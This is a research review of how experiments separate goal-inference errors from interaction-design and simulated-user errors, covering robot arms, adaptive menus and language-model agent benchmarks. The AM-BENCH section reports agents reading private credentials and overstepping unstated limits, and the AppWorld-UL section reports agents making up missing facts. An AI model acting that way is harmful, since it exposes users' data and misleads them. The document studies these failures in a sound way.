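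The study includes a lower bound for comparison but no upper bound, so it does not show how much inference could still improve. The 1.29 from the NOPA study, which would be 129% on this scale, can't serve as the upper bound because it comes from a different planner and a different setting. Zhang and colleagues describe their household setting as only partly visible to the helper, whereas the helper in the NOPA study could see the whole home.

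Their other results show that a planner needs more than one good guess at the goal. The speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the trained model proposed only its most probable goal, and to 5.2% when the training no longer rewarded it for keeping several possibilities open. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their estimates changed so often that the helper kept reversing direction and never picked anything up. More stable estimates would solve this, but an action rule that waits before changing course might too. Using the same planner throughout shows which estimates work best with that planner, but the ranking might differ with one that waits longer before changing course.

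In a study with 12 people, the trained model gave a speedup of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash gave 23.4%, but the difference was not significant. The untrained small model gave 2.6%, so the benefit of training carried over from the simulated user to real people.

### A told goal is also early and certain

A helper told the true goal at the start of a task never has to wait for evidence of it. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) separates the value of knowing the goal from the value of knowing it early. In its experiment, 196 people worked with virtual robots on a screen. Each person clicked on a task, and an avatar moved towards it while the robot moved towards a task of its own. Some tasks needed only the avatar or the robot, and others needed both.

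Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot followed its original plan unless that plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned only after the avatar arrived at the task the person had chosen, which was when it learned the choice. The predictive robot replanned while the avatar was still moving. For half the participants, it received the true choice when the person clicked, and for the other half, it inferred the choice from the avatar's curved path and was wrong about 27% of the time.

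The reactive robot finished 0.52 seconds sooner than the fixed one on average, and the predictive robot that knew the goal finished another 0.69 seconds sooner. Both the reactive robot and this predictive robot receive the true goal and plan in the same way, so the 0.69 seconds measure the benefit of receiving it early. The predictive robot that had to infer the goal finished 0.47 seconds sooner than the reactive one, which is 68% of that benefit. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot that knew the goal 1.44 points above the reactive robot, and the one that inferred it 0.91 points above. An early guess, though often wrong, therefore helped more than receiving the true goal at the end of the movement, at least in short tasks where the robot could quickly change its plan.

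One measure instead favored the robot that had to infer the choice. That robot completed 1.7 more single-person tasks over the whole experiment than the robot that knew the choice. Liu and colleagues suspect that the inferring robot sometimes guessed wrong and took a different task. A count of completed tasks would have made the less accurate robot look more helpful.

A helper that is told the goal is also certain of it, so it never has to hedge. Suppose a household helper thinks there is a 55% chance that the user wants the plates on the kitchen table and a 45% chance that the user wants them on the coffee table. It puts them on the kitchen table and is wrong. This is an inference error, because the goal it considered most probable was not the user's. But a better action rule would have avoided the failure by handing the plates to the user. If the experimenter supplies the true goal, the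 failure disappears and seems to be due entirely to inference.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by varying how they give the helper the true goal. They could supply it only when the ordinary helper usually becomes confident, which would preserve the delay. They could also give the helper a short list of possible goals and assign the true one a probability of 0.6, so that the helper would still have to decide whether to act, wait or ask. For a robot arm, they can give the robot the true goal and replay a user's recorded joystick inputs, although those inputs cannot change in response to the robot's new movements.

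## What happens when a language-model agent is given everything the user knows?

Most of the robots and household helpers in these experiments had to infer a goal from someone's movements. A language-model agent starts with a written request and can ask about anything the request leaves out. To create a known-goal condition for such an agent, experimenters write down everything the user could have told it and add this to its instructions. The agent then no longer has to guess the goal or question the user about it. Any gain in performance therefore includes the effects of failing to ask, wording questions badly and misreading answers, as well as the inference errors that the same comparison measures for a robot arm.

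### Moving facts from the request to the user

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks in a simulated set of nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. An agent completes a task by calling the apps' functions, and automatic tests check that it made all the right changes and no wrong ones. The researchers started with tasks whose requests contained everything the agent needed, then altered them by hand so that the agent also needs something only the user knows.

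The alterations create three kinds of gap. In an underspecified task, the user leaves out a detail the agent needs, such as which of two workout notes to attach to an email. In an infeasible task, the user asks for something impossible, such as forwarding a message to an address that doesn't exist. In a confirmation task, the user wants the agent to check with them before going ahead if a stated condition is met. For example, the user's brother has sent money for an order, and the agent should ask if the amount doesn't match the total price. Of the 516 tasks, 306 contain one kind of gap and 210 combine two or three.

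A simulated user has the missing facts as a list of questions and answers. When the agent sends a message, the simulated user decides whether it matches a question on the list. If so, the simulated user gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it tells the agent to find out or decide for itself.

Chen and colleagues then ran one agent, which used GPT-5.5 and worked by writing code, in three conditions. In the hidden-knowledge condition, the user refuses to reveal anything. In the default condition, the user answers questions. In the oracle-knowledge condition, the agent receives the whole list at the start.

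| Type of task | Needed questions asked (default) | Success, hidden knowledge | Success, default (stricter measure) | Success, oracle knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 51.0% | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Infeasible | 80.4% | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Confirmation | 75.1% | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 56.5% | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 63.8% | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

The oracle score of 78.1% and the default score of 41.8% use different measures. The ordinary measure, used for the oracle score, checks only whether the agent completed the task. The stricter measure, used for the default score, also requires the agent to have asked every question on the list. An agent that attaches the right note by luck passes only the ordinary measure. Chen and colleagues report the default condition only on the stricter measure, so its score on the ordinary measure is at least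 41.8%, and the gap between the default and oracle conditions is at most 36.3 points.

The true gap may be several points smaller. Chen and colleagues report that agents had asked 100% of the needed questions in the tasks they completed. If that figure is exact, no agent succeeded by luck and the two measures agree. But GPT-5.5 completed 24.5% of the underspecified tasks when the user refused to answer, so it clearly can succeed by luck. In the default condition, it never asked the needed question in 49% of the underspecified tasks. If it completed those by luck at the same rate, its ordinary score on underspecified tasks would be about 50% instead of 38.2%, and the gap on underspecified tasks would be 33 points instead of 45.

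Even with all the answers, the agent completed only 78.1% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% of the original tasks. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, some alterations add work as well as removing information. In one task, for example, the user's liked songs are now in a separate playlist, which the agent has to identify before it can use them. Second, the oracle condition splits the information between the request and a separate list, and agents do not always combine the two. Some lists also contain an answer that the user later takes back. One user asks to return the last 32 orders, then changes this to 4 after learning that there aren't that many. The 78.1% may therefore be slightly lower than the agent would achieve with one clear, complete request.

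### What the gap contains

Chen and colleagues describe five ways in which the agents failed. Some never noticed that a request was incomplete or impossible. Some noticed but made up the missing fact. Others asked, but so vaguely that the user could not help. Some received a correct answer but then forgot a requirement from the original request. Others asked several questions at once and then matched the answers to the wrong questions. The oracle condition removes most of these failures together, so the gap alone does not show which is the most common.

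The question counts offer a rough breakdown. Each underspecified task has exactly one question on its list, so GPT-5.5 asked the needed question in 51.0% of these tasks. It asked and also succeeded in 38.2%. Suppose the tasks in which it asked were as easy as the rest. With oracle knowledge it would then succeed in 83.3% of both groups, and the 45.1-point gap divides as follows:

never asked the needed question: 49.0% × 83.3% = 40.8 points

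asked, but failed later: 51.0% × 83.3% − 38.2% = 4.3 points

The same calculation for infeasible tasks gives 15.8 and 2.8 points. The larger figures are somewhat too high, because they count lucky guesses as failures. They also combine several faults, because an agent that asks too vague a question counts as not having asked. Only 42% of GPT-5.5's questions in underspecified tasks matched the list.

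Other models fail more often after asking the needed question. Kimi K2.6 also asked it in 51.0% of the underspecified tasks but succeeded in only 28.4%. It may have made poor use of the answers, or it may have been worse at operating the apps. An oracle condition for Kimi would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues ran that condition only with GPT-5.5.

Like the household helper that put the plates on the wrong table, an agent that attaches the wrong note has made an inference error that a better action rule could have prevented. Here, the agent could have asked the user. When an agent can ask, its interaction design therefore affects how well it estimates the user's goal.

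### Making the agent ask

An experimenter can narrow down the causes by telling the agent that something is missing without saying what. If the agent still falls short, the cause cannot be a failure to notice the gap. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 coding problems in *AMBIG-SWE*. In the full setting, the coding agent received the original description of the problem. In the hidden setting, it received a short summary without the crucial details. In the interaction setting, it received the summary and an instruction to ask questions, which a simulated user with the full description could answer.

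When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance in the full setting. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Unlike the share of the range recovered by the household helpers, these percentages don't account for how well each model does with information hidden and without asking. For example, an agent that solves 40% of problems with information hidden, 45% by asking and 50% with full information reaches 90% of its full performance but recovers only half of the range between 40% and 50%.

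Unlike the full description, the simulated user could also tell the agent which files needed changing, if asked. This greatly helped weaker agents. Deepseek-v2 obtained file locations in 31% of problems and succeeded on those at nearly three times its rate on the others. The interaction and full settings therefore differ in the information available to the agent, as well as in whether there is a conversation.

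In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured whether agents notice missing information. They gave each agent either the full description or the summary and let it ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries. When the instruction stressed that success depended on asking, it failed to ask on only 18% and asked needlessly on 3% of the full descriptions. Under the same strong instruction, Llama 3.1 asked questions on nearly every task, including 93% of those with full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions. A line or two of instruction can change how often an agent asks, but the change is not always an improvement.

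The researchers also estimated how much the agents learned from their questions by measuring how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the agent's knowledge. Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same (0.179 and 0.171), but Qwen asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude roughly four. Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it could not find there. An experiment that measured only success would not detect the extra burden that Qwen's additional questions put on the user.

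Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 also learned almost the same amount from their questions, and each reached about 80% of its own performance in the full setting. Sonnet still solved many more problems because it was better at coding. Comparing each agent with its own full setting keeps this difference in coding ability from looking like a difference in communication.

### Missing goals and missing prohibitions

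Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which kind of missing information does the most harm in *AM-BENCH*. For each of 48 computer tasks, they made the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may read) either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it sees. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

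They scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints, including any that the request had left out. A run succeeded only if it did both. If an agent asked a question, nobody replied, so a run that stopped to ask normally counted as incomplete. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same agent on the same task with full information:

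estimated success = (successes in runs that did not ask + full-information success for runs that asked) / all runs

The table gives the results for complete requests and for requests with missing information.

| Request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
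| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely finished the task when they lacked the goal. When they lacked the constraints, they finished as often as usual but almost always did something the user would have forbidden, such as reading a file of private credentials. The user's replies raise completion from an estimated 13.8% to 38.0% when the goal is missing, but raise compliance only from an estimated 4.7% to 9.4% when the constraints are missing. Huang and colleagues conclude that clarification could recover unfinished work while leaving most constraint violations in place.

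With a complete request, 98.7% of runs complied, so the small estimated benefit does not mean that telling an agent the constraints would do little. The estimate is small because agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints. With full information, those runs would have had a 64.8% success rate, and 4.9% × 64.8% gives the estimated gain of 3.2 points. If every agent had asked and received a full answer, the same method would put success near the 76.5% rate for complete requests.

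Agents ask about missing goals more often than about missing prohibitions, probably because only a missing goal interrupts the work. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has to ask, guess or give up, but one that can open a credentials file can simply carry on. Violating an unstated rule may not always be the agent's fault, because a user who never mentioned the rule gave no evidence of it. A careful agent might still ask before opening private data.

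The choice of harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions of each task, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. DeepSeek's DS-Pro model asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, and the estimated benefit of replies was 27.2 points with NullClaw and 0.4 with OpenClaw. The model and the tasks were the same, so a researcher who tested only one harness could easily mistake its effect for a trait of the model.

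### Taking the user away

In some tasks the user has to act as well as answer questions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates calls to a phone company's technical support. The agent can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the user can turn off airplane mode or reinsert the SIM card. The simulated user operates a mock phone and reports what it shows.

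The researchers compared three modes on 114 tasks. In the default mode, the agent talks to the user. In the no-user mode, the agent operates the phone itself. In the oracle-plan mode, the agent is given every step of the solution but still has to get the user to carry out some of them. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default mode, and o4-mini solved 42%. These scores are 18 and 25 percentage points lower than in the no-user mode, where the models therefore solved about 52% and 67%.

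Barres and colleagues attribute the drops to the difficulty of communicating and sharing control, but the two modes also differ in other ways. In the no-user mode, the agent starts with a ticket that summarizes the problem and states what would count as solving it. In the default mode, the agent has to get this information from the user and has no direct access to the phone. In one example, the phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. The no-user agent checks the phone's status and sees both faults at once. In the default mode, the simulated user runs the same check but reports only the airplane mode and the lack of signal, so the agent learns about the SIM card several messages later.

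The simulated user is instructed to reveal information gradually and to carry out only one action at a time, which contributes to the drop. A more forthcoming user would probably make the drop smaller. Agents also tended to do better with a patient office worker who knows the basics of a phone than with an anxious retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing.

Both models did better in the oracle-plan mode than in the default mode, and o4-mini gained more. Barres and colleagues also tried a version of the company's rules with more detailed troubleshooting steps. This slightly improved results in the default and no-user modes but worsened them for both models in the oracle-plan mode, where the agent already has the exact solution. The researchers suspect that a second set of steps confuses the agent, but they did not test this explanation.

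On longer tasks, the gap between the default and no-user modes narrowed from 30–40 points to less than 20. Tasks with more than seven actions had success rates close to zero in the default mode, and the no-user agent also struggled with them, so the narrower gap does not mean that communication became easier. When an agent cannot solve a problem alone, removing the user reveals little about how well it communicates. Both models date from April 2025, so the size of the drops may not hold for current ones.

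### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Removing a simulated user also removes its mistakes, which are a third source of failure alongside inference errors and interaction-design errors. Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample for places where the simulated user broke its instructions, misused its tools or said something inconsistent. They found errors in 47% of the conversations about airline bookings, 40% about retail orders and 16% about phone support. They attribute the lower rate in phone support to the mock phone, which limits what the user can do and report.

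Many of these errors did no harm. Critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete, occurred in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of phone-support conversations. According to the table's caption, phone support had no critical errors, but the figure is 6%, or 3 of 50 conversations, in both the table and the main text. If that rate is typical, the simulated user could account for at most about 6 of the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost. But with only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

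The simulated user in AppWorld-UL has a narrower role, and Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of its 312 replies to be wrong. They checked tasks with a single kind of gap, which had about one reply each, so wrong replies can explain few of the failures on those tasks. GPT-5.5's score still varied between 39.2% and 44.5% depending on which model played the user. Correct replies may also be unrealistic, because this simulated user never reveals more than the agent asks for, whereas a real person might answer a vague question by mentioning what the agent needs.

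*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent, GPT-4o, handled retail orders throughout. Its success rate with simulated users ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the user. For the comparison with people, the researchers ran the agent five times on each task with simulated users, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five.

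The agent's success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated users, by design, and a similar 45.2% with US participants. But the averages are close partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of this is probably chance, since failed runs sometimes succeed when repeated. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that testing with a single simulated user would not reveal.

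Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. In the conversations with simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In those with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Real users more often gave ambiguous replies, misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions. A team that relied on simulated users would therefore spend more effort on the agent's execution and less on helping it cope with unclear users. However, an agent that checked ambiguous replies might have prevented some of the failures blamed on the user.

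A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favorably.

These faults can distort a known-goal comparison in opposite directions. A simulated user that gives wrong answers lowers the default score, which makes the gap between it and the oracle score look too large. One that volunteers the missing facts raises the default score and makes the gap look too small. Experimenters can check for the first problem by reading the replies, but to detect the second, they must compare the simulated user with real people. People also change their minds mid-conversation, which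 a fixed list of answers cannot represent.

### Models alone and models with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had all the information with models that had to get it from people. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a person with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers gave the full scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They also asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through the scenarios, either with one of these models or with any other source they would normally use.

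The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People without one of these models, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, chose the right action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

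On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. Roughly 26 points were therefore lost before the model gave a relevant suggestion, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. The larger loss came after the model had already mentioned something relevant, which a comparison of only the first and last figures would not have shown.

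To understand the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. In 7 of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. But the models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

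The later loss has a different explanation. A person without medical training may not be able to pick the right condition from a list that is mostly wrong. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The models' replies could have included the symptoms that supported each suggestion or a question that would rule some out.

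There was little doubt about what the participants wanted, since they were all trying to identify the problem and decide what to do. Their difficulties therefore had more to do with exchanging facts and presenting advice than with inferring a goal. However, the comparison changes both what the model is told and who makes the decision. A model on its own receives the whole scenario and gives the final answer, whereas in the other condition a person describes the scenario and decides. Giving the model the full scenario and letting a person decide after reading its advice would separate the effects of these two changes.

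Bean and colleagues also replaced each participant with a simulated one. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results varied less and only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

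## What happens when the experimenter decides how often the assistant guesses right?

A known-goal condition shows how an assistant performs when its guess is always right, but real assistants are right only some of the time. To study them, experimenters can replace the inference system with scripted guesses, deciding in advance whether the assistant will have the right goal on each trial. They can then set the level of accuracy and test every interaction design at each level.

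This lets them test whether the best design depends on how often the guess is right. Suppose design A saves g seconds compared with design B when the guess is right, but loses l seconds when it is wrong. If a share q of the guesses are wrong, A is faster on average when:

(1 − q) × g > q × l, or q < g / (g + l)

If interaction design A is 2 seconds faster than design B when the assistant guesses right and 6 seconds slower when it guesses wrong, A is the better choice only when fewer than 25% of the guesses are wrong. If A is faster in both cases, the assistant's accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

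### Lists and toolbars

An adaptive menu highlights, moves or copies the items that the software expects the user to need next. Early studies mostly compared a complete adaptive menu with an ordinary one, so a poor result could come from bad predictions or from a bad way of showing them. *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (Tsandilas and schraefel, 2005) therefore used simulated predictions. Twelve people looked for a named country in a randomly ordered list of 50, with four or eight names highlighted. The experimenters set how often the target was among the highlighted names, at 100%, 80% or 60% of the tasks.

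One design only changed the background colour of the suggested names. The other also shrank the remaining names from 18 pixels high to as little as 3, which more than halved the height of the list. It provided a magnifying lens for reading them. Averaged over both designs, five selections took 11.7 seconds at 100% accuracy, 21.3 seconds at 80% and 29.1 seconds at 60%.

The shrinking design was slightly faster than highlighting alone at 100% accuracy, because people had less distance to cover with the mouse, but it slowed down more as accuracy fell. This interaction between accuracy and design was statistically significant. At 60% accuracy, each selection took 6.3 seconds with the shrinking design and about 5.3 seconds with highlighting alone (inferred from the averages). The shrunken names were also harder to hit, and at the two lower accuracy levels people made 105 selection errors with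 the shrinking design and 42 with highlighting alone, in 2,880 selections each.

Wrong suggestions also made the right ones less useful. People took 2.31 seconds to select a correctly highlighted name at 100% accuracy and 2.70 seconds at 60%. These averages limit the effect of extreme delays. At 60% accuracy, people took more than 8 seconds to find a highlighted target in 78 of 1,728 measured tasks, often because they missed it and searched the whole list. At 100% accuracy, they never took that long. Tsandilas and schraefel attribute the slowdown to people relying less on the suggestions. But they had told participants whether accuracy would be "low", "high" or "perfect", so the labels may have contributed.

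They also argue that suggestions saved time even at 60% accuracy, because 6.3 seconds is less than the 8.73 seconds people needed to find an unsuggested name with the highlighting design. This comparison is weak because the experiment had no plain list. People who check the highlighted names first may take longer to find an unsuggested name than they would in a plain list.

Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, compared two adaptive interfaces, at 30% and 70% accuracy, with an unchanging baseline. Their participants were eight colleagues who were expert users of Microsoft Office. The split interface copied predicted buttons to a separate toolbar and left the originals in place. The moving interface put them near their original location, which made the layout less stable.

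People were significantly faster with the split interface than with the unchanging one. They were also faster with the moving interface, but that difference fell just short of significance. Both adaptive interfaces were faster at 70% accuracy than at 30%. When the split interface made a helpful suggestion, people used it 93% of the time at 70% accuracy and 81% of the time at 30%. These results show that higher accuracy helps, but not that the best interface depends on accuracy.

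Unlike in the experiment with the country names, the researchers in the 2006 experiment scripted the user's tasks instead of the guesses. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) explains that they used one prediction algorithm throughout and changed its accuracy by giving people different sequences of buttons to press. A sequence with many repeats is easier to predict, but it may also be easier to carry out. Comparing the two sequences on the unchanging interface provides a check, because any difference in speed there cannot come from the suggestions.

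### Accuracy and predictability

Two years later, in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) asked whether users benefit more from accurate suggestions or predictable ones. Twenty-three people clicked buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. They could find each button in its usual menu or, if the software had guessed correctly, on an eight-button adaptive toolbar. In the predictable condition, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the random condition, a script chose its contents. The toolbar contained the needed button 50% or 70% of the time.

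| Measure | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 196 | 199 | 176 | 177 |
| Correct suggestions used | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Useful (1–7) | 3.36 | 3.73 | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| Frustrating (1–7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| In control (1–7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |

Gajos and colleagues found that raising accuracy from 50% to 70% saved about 20 seconds and increased use of the toolbar, while predictability had no significant effect on either. This surprised them, because they had expected predictability to have the greater effect on satisfaction and on how often people used the toolbar. The random toolbar with 70% accuracy was also more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50%. Predictability did make people feel more in control, as did accuracy.

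The comparison between accuracy and predictability depends on the size of each change. A rise of 20 percentage points in accuracy and a switch from random buttons to recent ones cannot be measured on the same scale, and a rise of 5 points might have mattered less than predictability. Still, the random toolbar was an extreme case of an algorithm that users cannot follow, so the lack of an effect on speed is informative.

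The best choice for speed did not depend on accuracy. The predictable toolbar was negligibly slower than the random one at both levels, by 3 seconds at 50% accuracy and 1 second at 70%. Predictability lowered the frustration rating by 0.73 points at 50% accuracy but raised it by 0.18 at 70%, perhaps because people have less need to understand an algorithm that is usually right. But the researchers tested only the separate effects of accuracy and predictability, so this difference could be chance.

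The experiment also tests interaction design less directly than the one with country names, because predictability is a property of the rule that chooses the buttons, and the toolbar looked the same in all four conditions. The toolbar left the ordinary menus unchanged, so people could ignore a bad suggestion after a glance. The shrinking list changed the items people needed after a wrong suggestion, which is probably why accuracy mattered so much to the choice of design there.

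Higher accuracy can have drawbacks that completion times don't measure. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which accurate adaptive menus made people faster but less aware of the features they had not used. In a follow-up, high accuracy also made people perform worse on new tasks.

### A robot arm with the right or wrong target

With a robot arm, the user may have to overcome a wrong guess physically. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, describe arbitration as blending:

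robot's action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

The arm's velocity is (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input, P is the robot's planned motion, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full autonomy). Suppose the user steers right towards the box at a speed of 1, while the robot has chosen the bottle and plans to move left at the same speed. The arm moves right at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when α is 0.3, but left at 0.4 when α is 0.7. If the robot had also chosen the box, the arm would move right at a speed of 1 in both cases.

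With α at exactly 0.5, the opposing movements cancel and the arm stops. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) proves that the user can almost always get out of such a position. The arm stops only if (1 − α) × u + α × p = 0, where u and p are the movements the user and the robot want. If the user chooses a different u, the movements normally no longer cancel. The exceptions are a robot that exactly cancels every possible input and one that takes full control and plans to stay still. The proof does not limit how long the escape takes.

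In the experiment, α depended on the robot's confidence in its target:

c = max(0, 1 − d / D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm position to the predicted object, and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 80 cm and the bottle is 20 cm away, confidence in the bottle is 0.75. The timid setting increased α with confidence but capped it at a level that left the user some control. The aggressive setting gave the robot control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

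Eight students moved their own arms to steer HERB, a two-armed robot, towards the farther of two objects. Each student used both settings on four kinds of task. The robot's policy was either right or wrong, and the target was either easy to reach or at the limit of the interface's reach. In the right trials, the researchers told the robot the goal. In the wrong trials, the robot chose the object nearest the user's arm position, which was the wrong one until the user reached far enough towards the other. The researchers therefore controlled the first guess, but the user's movements determined how long a wrong guess lasted.

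The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong policies added 30.1 seconds, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. When the robot was wrong, timid help was significantly faster than aggressive help. When it was right, aggressive help was faster for every user on hard tasks, and the two settings were about equal on easy ones. So the best setting depended on whether the guess was right, as with the shrinking list.

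Users mostly preferred whichever setting was faster. All the users preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and they clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. On easy tasks when the robot was right, opinions were split. Some users chose the timid setting even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

### How often can an aggressive robot be wrong?

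Averaged over all trials, aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower, but the robot was wrong by design in half of them. The average therefore doesn't show that robots should be timid. Dragan and colleagues made this point in their 2013 account of the experiment and calculated that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases.

The two figures together give a rough estimate of the time saved or lost in each kind of trial. With equal numbers of right and wrong trials, an average loss of 19.4 seconds means l is 38.8 seconds larger than g. A threshold of 16% means g / (g + l) = 0.16. If both figures come from the same averages, aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and lost about 48 seconds when it was wrong.

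The threshold therefore depends on how bad the scripted errors were. Dragan and colleagues made the wrong trials as bad as they could while still letting the user correct the robot, which "stubbornly" kept its first target. If a real system recovered sooner and each error added 24 seconds instead of 48, the threshold would rise to 9 / (9 + 24), or about 27%. It would also rise if more of the tasks were hard, because aggressive help saved the most time on those. The 16% figure applies to this mix of tasks and errors, and it is imprecise because the study had only eight participants.

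Later publications give broader advice based on the study. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. Their 2013 journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, adds the robot's confidence in the user and the characteristics of the individual user. The account by Dragan and colleagues from the same year gives the reasons. A robot should help more when the user is likely to find the task difficult, and users were evenly split between the two settings on easy tasks when the robot had the right target. That account has the same eight participants and the same times as the first report, so it adds only interpretation. The four-to-four split shows that people's preferences differ, but not which people will prefer which setting.

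### Two studies that disagreed

Dragan and Srinivasa also used their results to explain a disagreement in earlier research. You and Hauser (2011), in *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input*, had people control an arm with a mouse, using five strategies that gave the robot different amounts of control over the motion. By Dragan's account, the users preferred a fully autonomous mode in which they only clicked on the goal. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, tested a wheelchair-mounted arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. The autonomous mode took much less effort than the manual one, but users were not correspondingly more satisfied with it.

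Task difficulty is the proposed explanation. You and Hauser's users had to move an arm through a complex simulated environment, where autonomy saved a lot of time. Kim and colleagues' users picked up and placed everyday objects, which took about the same time in both modes. These conditions resemble the hard and easy tasks with HERB when the robot had the right target. All the HERB users favoured aggressive help on the hard tasks, but they disagreed about it on the easy ones.

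This explanation is plausible, but the two earlier studies differed in more than difficulty. One used a simulation and the other a physical arm, which people practised with weekly for three weeks. Those using the manual mode became much faster, which could also have made them more satisfied with it. Because Dragan and Srinivasa also judge the difficulty of the earlier tasks by how much time autonomy saved, it is hard to distinguish a preference for help on difficult tasks from a preference for the faster mode. A stronger test would vary difficulty within one study, as Dragan and Srinivasa did with HERB, but with more people and users who need such an arm in daily life.

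### How scripted errors differ from real ones

Scripted errors may be more random than real ones. When the list of countries omitted the target from its suggestions, it highlighted random names. Findlater and Gajos point out that the lower-accuracy conditions may therefore also have seemed less predictable, so the experiment may have varied more than accuracy. If a real menu keeps suggesting yesterday's files, users can learn to discount those suggestions. Findlater and Gajos suggest starting with a real algorithm's suggestions and changing just enough of them to reach the desired accuracy, while keeping its behaviour otherwise as similar as possible. Everyone can then perform the same selections in every condition.

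Errors may also be more frequent than in a product people would choose to use, and users notice. In the 2008 toolbar experiment, people estimated the two accuracy levels at 50.0% and 69.0% on average, almost exactly right. A smaller group, whose eye movements were tracked, looked at the adaptive toolbar first 66% of the time at the lower accuracy and 79% at the higher. In the experiment with country names, however, nine of the 12 participants were too pessimistic and thought the 60% accurate list failed more than half the time.

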